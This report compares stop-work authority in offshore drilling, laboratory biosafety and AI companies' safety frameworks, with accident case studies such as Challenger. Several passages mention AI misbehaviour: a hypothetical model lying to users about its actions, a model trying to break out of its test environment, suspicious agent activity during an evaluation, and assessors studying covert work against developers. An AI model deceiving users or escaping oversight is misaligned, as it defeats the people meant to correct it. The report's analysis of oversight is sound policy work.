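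None of the laboratory rules that allow a halt specifies who may restart the work. Offshore, one person makes that decision, but in laboratories the institution must decide for itself how work restarts, even where an officer clearly has the authority to stop it.

### What universities and national laboratories add

Institutions can fill these gaps themselves. NIH lets them establish additional procedures and "any additional precautionary steps the institution deems appropriate", so a university could adopt a one-sentence rule allowing its biosafety officer to halt any experiment. It would be wise to specify who may restart the work as well.

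At the University of Alabama, work in a new laboratory can't begin until the biosafety officer has inspected it. This rule also applies when an existing research group moves into another room. The university's inspections go beyond NIH's requirements because they aren't limited to laboratories that use engineered genetic material. After the first inspection, the officer inspects level 2 laboratories once a year. The university's guidance on these inspections doesn't mention a power to close a laboratory that is already running. Researchers who failed to return their 2024 inventory and self-audit forms on time faced an unannounced inspection, but they could continue their work.

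At Virginia Tech, the committee reviews incidents, policy violations and the results of the biosafety officer's periodic inspections. The officer's findings therefore reach a body with more power than the officer, but only after the inspection is over.

Berkeley Lab, a Department of Energy laboratory in California, also relies on approval before work begins. The project lead describes the work, its risks and the controls in an online system and submits this plan to the biosafety office. The biosafety committee, the biosafety officer or both then review it. The project lead must resolve their comments before the laboratory authorises the work, and must later submit the plan for renewal.

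Berkeley Lab must also comply with Part 851, the rule that lets contractors' workers at Department of Energy sites stop work in imminent danger. Its biosafety officer and the technician who washes the glassware presumably both count as workers. If the airflow in a cabinet failed while someone was handling a dangerous pathogen, either of them could stop the work, provided that they followed the laboratory's procedures. At a university that had added nothing to NIH's rules, a biosafety officer facing the same danger could only advise, because a different agency's rules apply.

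### NIH's plan to replace the Guidelines

NIH is now rewriting its rules. On 9 September 2025, nearly 50 years after the first version of the Guidelines, it launched what it called a comprehensive effort to modernise biosafety oversight (NIH, 2025). It held six regional listening sessions and, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, considered more than 200 comments while writing the draft. In 2025 and again in 2026, ABSA International, the professional association for biosafety staff, surveyed practitioners about possible changes (ABSA International, 2026).

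The draft came out on 19 August 2026, and the public can comment until 19 October. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) targets autumn 2026 for the final policy, which would take effect six months after publication. The current Guidelines will therefore apply until at least spring 2027.

The draft would extend NIH's rules beyond genetic engineering to natural pathogens that infect people, to toxins and to prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. But the biosafety officer would still have no express power to halt work. Under the full text in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the officer would inspect laboratories, report problems and violations, respond to incidents and investigate them, and give technical advice. Inspections would now include checking whether researchers follow the conditions of the committee's approval. Responding to an incident might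 well include clearing a room after a spill, but the officer would be acting only after something had gone wrong. A separate table from NIH (2026) summarises the most significant changes, none of which concerns authority to stop work.

The committee would not get an express power to suspend research either. This is odd, because NIH says it wants to strengthen biosafety committees and make them more consistent with the committees that oversee animal research and research on people, and it calls all three the "foundational pillars" of institutional oversight. Federal rules already let the other two suspend research that they have approved. Giving biosafety committees the same power would be an obvious first step toward consistency, and NIH could still add it after the comment period.

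The draft does strengthen the hold point. Researchers could no longer start a low-risk genetic experiment on the day they notify the committee, because all the research that the policy covers would need approval first. (The policy would stop covering genetically modified plants.) Approval would last at most three years, after which the investigator would have to resubmit the project for a completely new review. Researchers would also need approval before making any change that might affect the safety assessment.

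To keep this from overwhelming committees, NIH would let a single member approve some lower-risk work on the committee's behalf, which it doesn't permit now. That member could be the biosafety officer, who could then hold up a project before it began by declining to approve it or referring it to the full committee. The draft would not give the officer express authority to stop an experiment already under way.

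It would also become easier to find out which institutions have given their officers more power. Each institution would have to send NIH a written assurance that it will comply, setting out its lines of authority for biosafety. Where possible, it would have to link to public documents that describe the committee's powers and how the institution manages biosafety risks. A university that lets its biosafety officer stop work would probably say so there.

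NIH would have to approve the assurance before any research under the policy could go ahead, and it could later restrict or withdraw that approval. This would let the agency hold up such research across an entire institution. It can already halt whole categories of research. Experiments that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, were still paused in early September 2026. NIH says they will stay paused until it has settled how to carry out the government's new policy on high-risk research. The principal investigator can't decide to restart these experiments, but the agency with the power to stop them will rarely have staff in the laboratory when a biosafety cabinet fails.

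## What AI companies' written rules let safety staff decide

At OpenAI, safety staff test new models and an internal group recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee decides whether to release a model, and a committee of directors can then hold it back. Anthropic goes further in one respect by giving a named officer a share in the decision. Neither company's safety framework gives an ordinary tester the stop-work authority that a welder has on an offshore platform.

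A safety framework is a document in which an AI company publishes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards those capabilities require. Companies write their own frameworks and can mostly change them without a regulator's approval, whereas an offshore operator must follow the rule that BSEE wrote.

### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it would make an existing danger significantly worse, for example if it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could create an unprecedented danger, for example by helping an expert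 develop a highly dangerous new weapon.

If OpenAI plans to release a model that is very good at troubleshooting laboratory work with pathogens, testers will probably be the first to notice. OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that measures such capabilities, research teams for safety and alignment, and platform teams that enforce its usage policies. Before a release, staff run automated tests whose scores serve as a proxy for the dangerous capability. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from different parts of the company.

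The SAG then judges whether the model has reached High. Test scores alone don't decide this, and the group can first ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. If the model has reached High, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which explains how the harm could happen, how well the planned safeguards would prevent it and how much risk would remain. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones. OpenAI wants any further steps to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

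Every recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to deploy the model. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, which creates a hold point before release. But the chief executive, who also has customers and investors waiting for the launch, decides whether the model may pass it.

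### How much the SAG can decide

OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the participation of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The SAG therefore can't delay a launch by withholding its advice, even if it wants another month of tests, whereas many new experiments at a university can't start until its biosafety committee approves them.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, to renewable one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. SAG members therefore advise the same leadership that can replace them. American nuclear plants, by contrast, must have their quality staff report to managers who give them enough independence from cost and schedule pressures. SAG members may still give unwelcome advice, but one who had advised against two launches in a row might reasonably wonder about reappointment,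 and the framework offers members no specific protection.

The SAG does make the final decision on some questions. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. If the SAG found that a model had reached High, leadership would have to add safeguards, explain why the existing ones were good enough, or break a published promise.

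OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information, so an executive who overruled the group could expect colleagues to find out. This is probably the SAG's best source of influence, though it depends on employees asking.

A tester who disagrees with both the SAG and leadership has fewer options. Any employee can report a possible violation through OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, and the company promises to investigate and to correct violations that it confirms, but it does not promise to postpone the launch in the meantime. If a severe risk develops rapidly, OpenAI can ask the SAG to review a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate with leadership on any immediate response, but the SAG's role is still advisory.

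### The instruction to halt development

The Preparedness Framework contains one instruction to stop work. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after a model called Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed that threshold. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, objected that OpenAI had made the announcement and restarted its largest training run without first updating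 the framework. The campaign argued that the company was improvising safeguards at the moment it needed them.

OpenAI could reply that it had specified safeguards for Astra, including isolated test environments and additional monitoring, and that the framework doesn't clearly require it to publish them in a new edition first. The dispute shows that an automatic halt depends on people to decide whether the model is Critical and whether the new safeguards are good enough for work to continue. Under the framework, leadership has the final say on both.

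OpenAI has since proposed a hold point during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risks, as used in other safety-critical industries. A firm rule like this would let reviewers hold up a training run as well as a release. But OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still developing a framework to codify the practice.

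OpenAI described its practices again on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which says that determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. This is looser than the older Preparedness Framework, under which every Capabilities Report goes to the SAG. If the newer wording describes normal practice, leadership could receive some determinations that the SAG has never examined.

OpenAI has also built a faster way to stop a model. Control Room, which it announced on 9 November 2026, tracks and stops AI workloads. The system can cut off a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of receiving a stop order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI put the control in the infrastructure that runs its models, so research teams don't have to build their own shutdown mechanisms.

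This solves the technical part of the problem, but it also matters who may give the order, which IT之家 doesn't report. If any tester could give it, OpenAI's testers would have something close to stop-work authority. If a tester first had to persuade a manager, the 35 seconds would cover only the last and easiest part of the delay.

Events before the Hugging Face break-in suggest that who can decide to stop an AI system matters more than how fast it can be shut down. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a particular evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". A faster off switch would not have helped unless someone who disagreed with that advice had the authority to use it.

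### The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework covers smaller disasters, including a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

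Under this framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless additional measures reduce it enough. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, but OpenAI doesn't specify who approves it. The SAG's recommendations inform the company's written justification for accepting the risk. For more detail on who decides, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which gives leadership the final decision.

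Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. California can penalise OpenAI for not following the newer framework, but that framework omits the instruction to halt development at Critical and the SAG's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. If the campaign is right, OpenAI's strongest written commitments about its safety staff are in the older document, which has weaker legal backing. The reference to the older appendix might bring some of those commitments under the law, but the same appendix says the SAG cannot filibuster.

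The SAG, the head of safety systems, the general counsel and executive leadership can propose changes to the newer framework. OpenAI's legal staff oversee the process and decide which updates are necessary. The company then presents material changes to a committee of directors "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for their approval.

### The Safety and Security Committee

That committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), has the strongest power to block a release in OpenAI's published arrangements. In September 2024, the company made it an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee and the full board could delay a release until their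 safety concerns were addressed.

The committee's power gained a firmer legal basis when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to be satisfied that the nonprofit would keep its charitable purpose. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI.

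The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, so it would not ordinarily have authority over a separate company's decisions. Under the memorandum, a contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, which in practice is a veto. The committee can require protective measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model has passed every threshold in the company's framework.

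These are much broader grounds than the SAG's. If tests showed that a model was below High in all three tracked areas but often lied to its users about what it had done, the Preparedness Framework might not prevent its release, but the SSC still could. The memorandum also requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security matters.

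The memorandum is less clear about work inside the company. The committee oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", which suggests that it could intervene in a training run. But the memorandum mentions halting only releases, and lists this as the most drastic measure available. A cautious director might read that as permission to stop only launches. If so, the committee could keep a dangerous model from customers while OpenAI's own staff continued to run it.

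OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority, so it can't quietly reduce the committee to an advisory role. It made no similar promise about the SAG. Kolter has testified that the SSC formally requested two delays.

### Whether the committee can do the job

Critics mostly accept that the SSC has the authority to stop a release, but doubt that it has the time and information to know when it should. Not For Private Gain notes that all the SSC's members are part-time directors and finds no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, but OpenAI hasn't said what it provides for oversight.

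A committee without staff depends on what the company tells it. Kolter may attend all of the company's board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly receive, along with any additional material they get about AI safety and security. This access prepares him well to question an executive who presents a launch, but it is less useful for finding a problem that testers have noticed and executives have not thought important enough to mention. On an offshore platform, the person who sees the danger can stop the work, whereas at OpenAI a tester's warning has to pass through several layers of people with less power to act before it reaches the committee.

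The two boards also overlap almost completely. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not sit on the company's board, and the memorandum gave OpenAI one year from the restructuring to add a second such director. The campaign also questioned the recent appointments of David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, because they run businesses that are significant customers of OpenAI.

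A separate committee exists so that its members can refuse the company something it badly wants. Directors will find it harder to do that on the nonprofit's behalf if they have just approved the company's business plan. Overlap between the nonprofit's and the company's boards would matter less if directors followed the rule to consider only the mission, and those on both boards must take annual training in their duties.

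OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained what it counts as "relating to safety and security". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee could, for instance, reject a shorter testing schedule or insist on better monitoring of internal models. OpenAI could address much of this objection by publishing the clause, with little downside.

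### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the responsible scaling officer a more direct role in release decisions than the SAG has. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether to deploy it. The officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions.

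If both people have to agree, each has a veto. But the policy didn't say what would happen if they disagreed, and in most companies the chief executive would prevail. In 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, rather than a tester. A co-founder can probably refuse the chief executive more easily than an employee three levels down could, but also has a great deal to gain from the company's success.

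After the two decided to deploy a model that required this review, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the Trust can choose directors. The two did not need approval from either body, so neither had a hold point under this procedure. Both bodies could object, and the Trust could change the board's membership over time, but that would be a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

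Ordinary staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer, and Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation. As at OpenAI, a report didn't itself stop the work.

In the 2025 policy, Anthropic also pledged to stop training any model that needed security the company could not yet provide, and to wait until it could. Version 3, which replaced that policy in 2026, dropped the pledge. Even if a safety officer's job title stays the same, this change makes it harder for the officer to get a training run stopped. The officer could previously point to a promise the company had made before it knew what it would have to give up to keep it. Now the officer has to persuade colleagues that a pause is worth the losses, at the moment when those losses are most obvious.

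### What other companies promise, and when they may relax

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also keep release decisions above their testers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls for a corporate governance body to approve the safety case before the general release of a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) leaves the decision to senior managers. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI planned to make specific people responsible for reducing specific risks, but that responsibility does not necessarily include the power to hold back a model. University biosafety officers can likewise be responsible for a risk without having the power to stop the work.

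Several companies have also reserved the right to lower their standards in response to rivals. OpenAI may reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

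Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar exception, with a commitment to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's exception is implicit in its test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A model no longer meets that test once a rival's model enables the same outcome.

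These clauses are reasonable in that one company's restraint may achieve little if a dangerous capability is already freely available. But they weaken anyone inside the company who wants to delay a launch, because an executive can answer a safety concern by pointing to a competitor's release. On an offshore platform, nobody may restart a stopped crane on the grounds that the crew on the next platform is lifting with a frayed cable. OpenAI's conditions reduce this problem, since a public announcement and a confirmed release by a rival are hard to fake, but OpenAI would still judge for itself whether the overall risk had increased.

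### What the law adds

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who report dangers if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many of the testers at OpenAI and Anthropic. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, a developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The law also protects reports of violations of SB 53 itself and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

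This protection covers reporting a danger but not stopping the work. Suppose a tester sees a model trying to break out of its test environment, shuts down the run without permission and then reports the danger. SB 53 would protect the report, but the company could discipline the tester and argue that it was doing so because of the shutdown. An offshore worker could answer that argument better, because the regulations expressly make stopping dangerous work part of the worker's responsibility.

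Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's law on general-purpose AI models. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to assigning responsibility for the most serious risks, and to going ahead with a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. Each company chooses who makes that judgement. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks. The EU's AI Act also gives the European Commission, rather than companies' safety staff, the power to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

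Britain has no equivalent law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists "Power to stop" among the gaps in the country's approach to AI, along with whistleblower protection and controls on training and internal deployment.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already had such a committee. None of the reported terms gives safety staff a new power to stop work, and a company that ignored its auditor would apparently face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

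### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. Depending on their task, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training.

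The newsletter thezvi set out the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

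As far as is known, none of the four can halt a training run or a release. Their influence comes from what they tell OpenAI and what they publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't tell the public about its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, and outsiders know least about those models.

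In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that the agreements fall short of this, because in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, similarly complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees might discuss problems that have not reached a formal report.

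OpenAI responded that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. These points are fair, and four teams with partial access will probably learn more than outsiders who can only test a finished product. But the larger gap, as thezvi points out, is that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor with that job could find out how often leadership rejects the SAG's advice. Transluce may come closest to this in early 2027, when it hopes to return with access to information on how test results inform release decisions.

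*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the research organisation GovAI published before OpenAI signed its agreements, recommended continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways for assessors to escalate a concern. An assessor who found something alarming would then have someone to contact, but would have no power over the work unless the agreement also required that person to stop it.

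### The five questions, side by side

The table compares the powers of workers and officers in industry and laboratories with those at the two AI companies. The entry for Anthropic's officer describes the 2025 policy.

| Who holds the power | Grounds | Does the halt take effect before anyone else agrees? | Who may restart the work | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore worker | Imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm | Yes | The person with ultimate work authority | Operators must grant the power "without fear of reprisal" |
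| Biosafety officer | None, because the NIH Guidelines give no power to halt work | No | Question does not arise | None stated |
| Radiation safety officer (medical use) | "Unsafe operations" | Yes | Not stated | None in section 35.24 |
| OpenAI's safety staff, including the SAG | They may recommend against release if safeguards are inadequate, but have no stated power to halt work | No | Leadership makes all final decisions | SB 53 protects many of them when they report a danger, but not expressly when they stop work |
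| OpenAI's SSC | Safety and security concerns, even if the model is within the company's thresholds | Yes for a release, once the committee decides; unclear for training and internal use | Not stated, but presumably the committee, by giving approval | OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before materially changing its authority |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | The model needs stronger safeguards than it has | No, the officer decides with the chief executive | The chief executive and the officer | SB 53 protects reports of danger; the policy states none for refusing approval |

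## What accident investigations found about stop-work authority

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig could have halted the job that killed 11 people in April 2010, but carried on because they thought the well was sealed. At Texas Tech University, where a student lost three fingers in an explosion that January, the safety office had no authority to close a laboratory. Engineers saw the danger and advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger before it was lost in 1986, but their managers overruled them.

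### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP was leasing from Transocean, were preparing to leave a newly drilled well called Macondo. They first had to run a negative pressure test to check that the cement at the bottom was keeping oil and gas out. In this test, a crew replaces some of the heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater, so that less weight holds the oil and gas down, and then watches the gauges. If the cement is sound, pressure should not build up.

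During a test at Macondo, the drillpipe and a separate pipe, the kill line, gave conflicting readings. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*, the presidential commission on the oil spill found that fluid was flowing into the well, and that another fluid the crew had pumped down may have clogged the kill line. The commission called the failure to conduct and interpret the test properly a major contributing factor to the blowout.

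Two of BP's representatives on the rig, called well site leaders, were present during the test. One of them instead attributed the readings to a "bladder effect", the idea that heavy mud above a rubber seal was pressing on the fluid below. Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* describes the well site leaders' explanations as "facially implausible". But this well site leader was still defending the bladder effect to senior engineers several days after the blowout, which suggests that he believed it.

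Nobody on the Deepwater Horizon needed stop-work authority to ask for a second opinion about the test. Claims Journal (2011) reported that a knowledgeable BP engineer was visiting the rig, but nobody asked him about it. The commission thought the blowout might never have happened if someone had consulted him or an engineer on shore.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reconstructs the rest of the evening. The crew accepted the test at 7:55 p.m. and went on replacing mud with seawater. At about 8:50, oil and gas began to enter the well. At 9:08, the crew paused to inspect the returning fluid, which looked fine. They then began sending it overboard, bypassing the tanks where a rise in volume would have warned them of the leak. At about 9:31, they noticed an odd pressure reading, shut down the pumps and looked for a fault in the rig's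 valves and pipes. Within nine minutes, oil and gas erupted onto the drilling floor.

Federal rules did not yet require operators to give offshore workers stop-work authority, so anyone who halted the job had to rely on company policy for protection. The crew controlled the pumps and stopped them twice that evening, so they were able to halt the job, but they did not correctly understand why they should. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that they were neither idle nor complacent. They believed the test had succeeded, so they were inclined to attribute later warning signs to something minor.

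The mistake also misled the mudlogger on duty. BP had hired mudloggers to monitor data from the well as a backup to the drilling crew. He sat in a windowless office near the drilling floor and missed some of the discussions about the test. His only reason for assuming the test had succeeded was that the crew had moved on to the next step. Believing this, he would have had little reason to stop the work, even with clear authority to do so.

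### What the crew had said about reprisals

Five weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, Transocean had Lloyd's Register Group review safety on the rig. Two inspectors visited from 12 to 16 March and spoke to at least 40 Transocean workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman. Energy Voice reported that about 54% of workers on the rig feared reprisals for reporting problems, compared with 43% across the four rigs reviewed.

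The inspectors attributed this fear to decisions made at Transocean's Houston headquarters rather than to the rig's own leaders, according to *From a Transocean Survey* (2010), a blog post quoting the New York Times. One worker was "petrified" of dropping something from a height, even into a closed-off area, because it might get them fired. However, Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) quotes a finding that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the rig's own crew could fix the problem.

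There is only weak evidence that fear kept the crew from stopping work on 20 April. The reported findings are about raising problems rather than halting a job, and the Chemical Safety Board describes a crew who misunderstood the well. Fear could still have contributed, since a nervous worker may be quicker to accept a colleague's reassuring explanation, but some of the people who could have told investigators whether this happened died in the explosion.

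The survey shows why a written right to stop work might not be enough. Regulators later made stop-work authority compulsory offshore, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that the rules did too little to protect workers from retaliation.

### The explosion at Texas Tech

At Texas Tech, students were making explosive compounds for a research programme on detecting them. Their two principal investigators had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but only verbally. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* found that none of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict limit. A fifth-year graduate student and a first-year colleague wanted a single batch big enough for all their tests, so they made about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. No written rule required them to ask anyone first, and they did not consult the principal investigators.

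The students had found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet, and assumed a larger batch would behave the same way. On 7 January 2010, the older student wetted about half of the batch and broke up the clumps. He took off his goggles and walked away. When he came back to stir it once more, it detonated. He lost three fingers and suffered burns to his hands and face and an injury to one eye.

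The university's safety office inspected laboratories but could not shut them down, and saw itself as a "consultant". Its inspector and the chemistry department's safety adviser frequently found violations and reported them to the principal investigator and the head of department. Often nobody fixed the problem. Some principal investigators thought these reports were "building a case" against them, or said they could not "babysit" their students.

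The safety office reported to the vice president for administration and finance, but the provost and the vice president for research had the influence over researchers. Neither was required to receive the inspection reports, so the office also had little power when its recommendations didn't reach anyone who could enforce them.

The Chemical Safety Board told Texas Tech to enforce its chemical safety plan at every level and set up a system for reporting accidents and near misses. It also concluded that university safety inspectors should report directly to someone with the authority to make improvements. It did not recommend giving the safety office power to close laboratories. Texas Tech moved the office under the vice president for research, who controls internal research funds. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2015) closed its recommendation on enforcement after the university updated its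 plan and training. The safety office could therefore remain an adviser, though now to someone with more power over the laboratories.

This may have been a sensible priority. An inspector with stop-work authority could have stopped the work only by visiting during the few hours when the large batch was on the bench. A hold point before any increase in quantity would probably have protected the students better, because they would have had to ask permission before they began. But the power to close a laboratory might have made principal investigators take the earlier inspections more seriously.

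After the explosion maimed a student, every university in the programme voluntarily stopped its work with explosives until it had made safety changes and independent experts could audit its written procedures. The pause lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere. The programme also introduced yearly audits, with a stop-work order for any laboratory that failed to correct its weaknesses. These controls were stronger than any the safety office had had before.

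### The night before Challenger

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under a contract managed by NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would fall well below freezing overnight. They feared that cold rubber would seal the joints too slowly. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol raised the problem with Marshall at 5:45 p.m. In a longer conference call that began at 8:45, Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching if the O-rings were below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Joe Kilminster, who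 ran the company's booster programme, supported him.

The engineers succeeded briefly. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but would not launch against it, which in practice gave Thiokol a veto.

Larry Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the engineers' reasoning and complained that the limit might delay the launch until April. Thiokol's team asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of soot from earlier flights. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and at about 11 p.m. Kilminster recommended launching. When Marshall's shuttle manager asked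 whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, continued to object after the call. Marshall's managers told him that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity. They then phoned a more senior NASA official about other matters but did not mention the O-rings. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the recommended temperature limit.

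Thiokol's managers could veto the launch, but its engineers could only advise. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the managers reversed their position and recommended launching at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, to accommodate a major customer. Mason, one of the managers, testified that Marshall's comments had made little difference to his own thinking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has much the same advisory role as the engineers had.

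NASA had also placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985, after earlier damage to the O-rings. Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row, and the officials above him did not know it existed. A hold point offers little protection from a manager's misjudgement if that manager can waive it without telling anyone more senior.

### Who had to prove what

Boisjoly told the commission that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Normally, a contractor had to show its equipment was ready to fly. Lund said, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He agreed that the roles had switched that evening, although he realised this only days later.

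Nobody could have proved that the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the seals had worked on the day. An engineer who claimed to have proved that every seal would fail would have been wrong. Boisjoly could show that the cold increased the risk, but he did not have the data to quantify it when the others asked.

A readiness review is supposed to stop a shuttle launch when there is serious doubt about safety. Once objectors have to prove danger, the launch can go ahead despite that doubt. The later offshore rule sets a much lower threshold, since a worker needs only a reasonable expectation of serious harm to stop a job. Boisjoly's photographs would arguably have met that standard.

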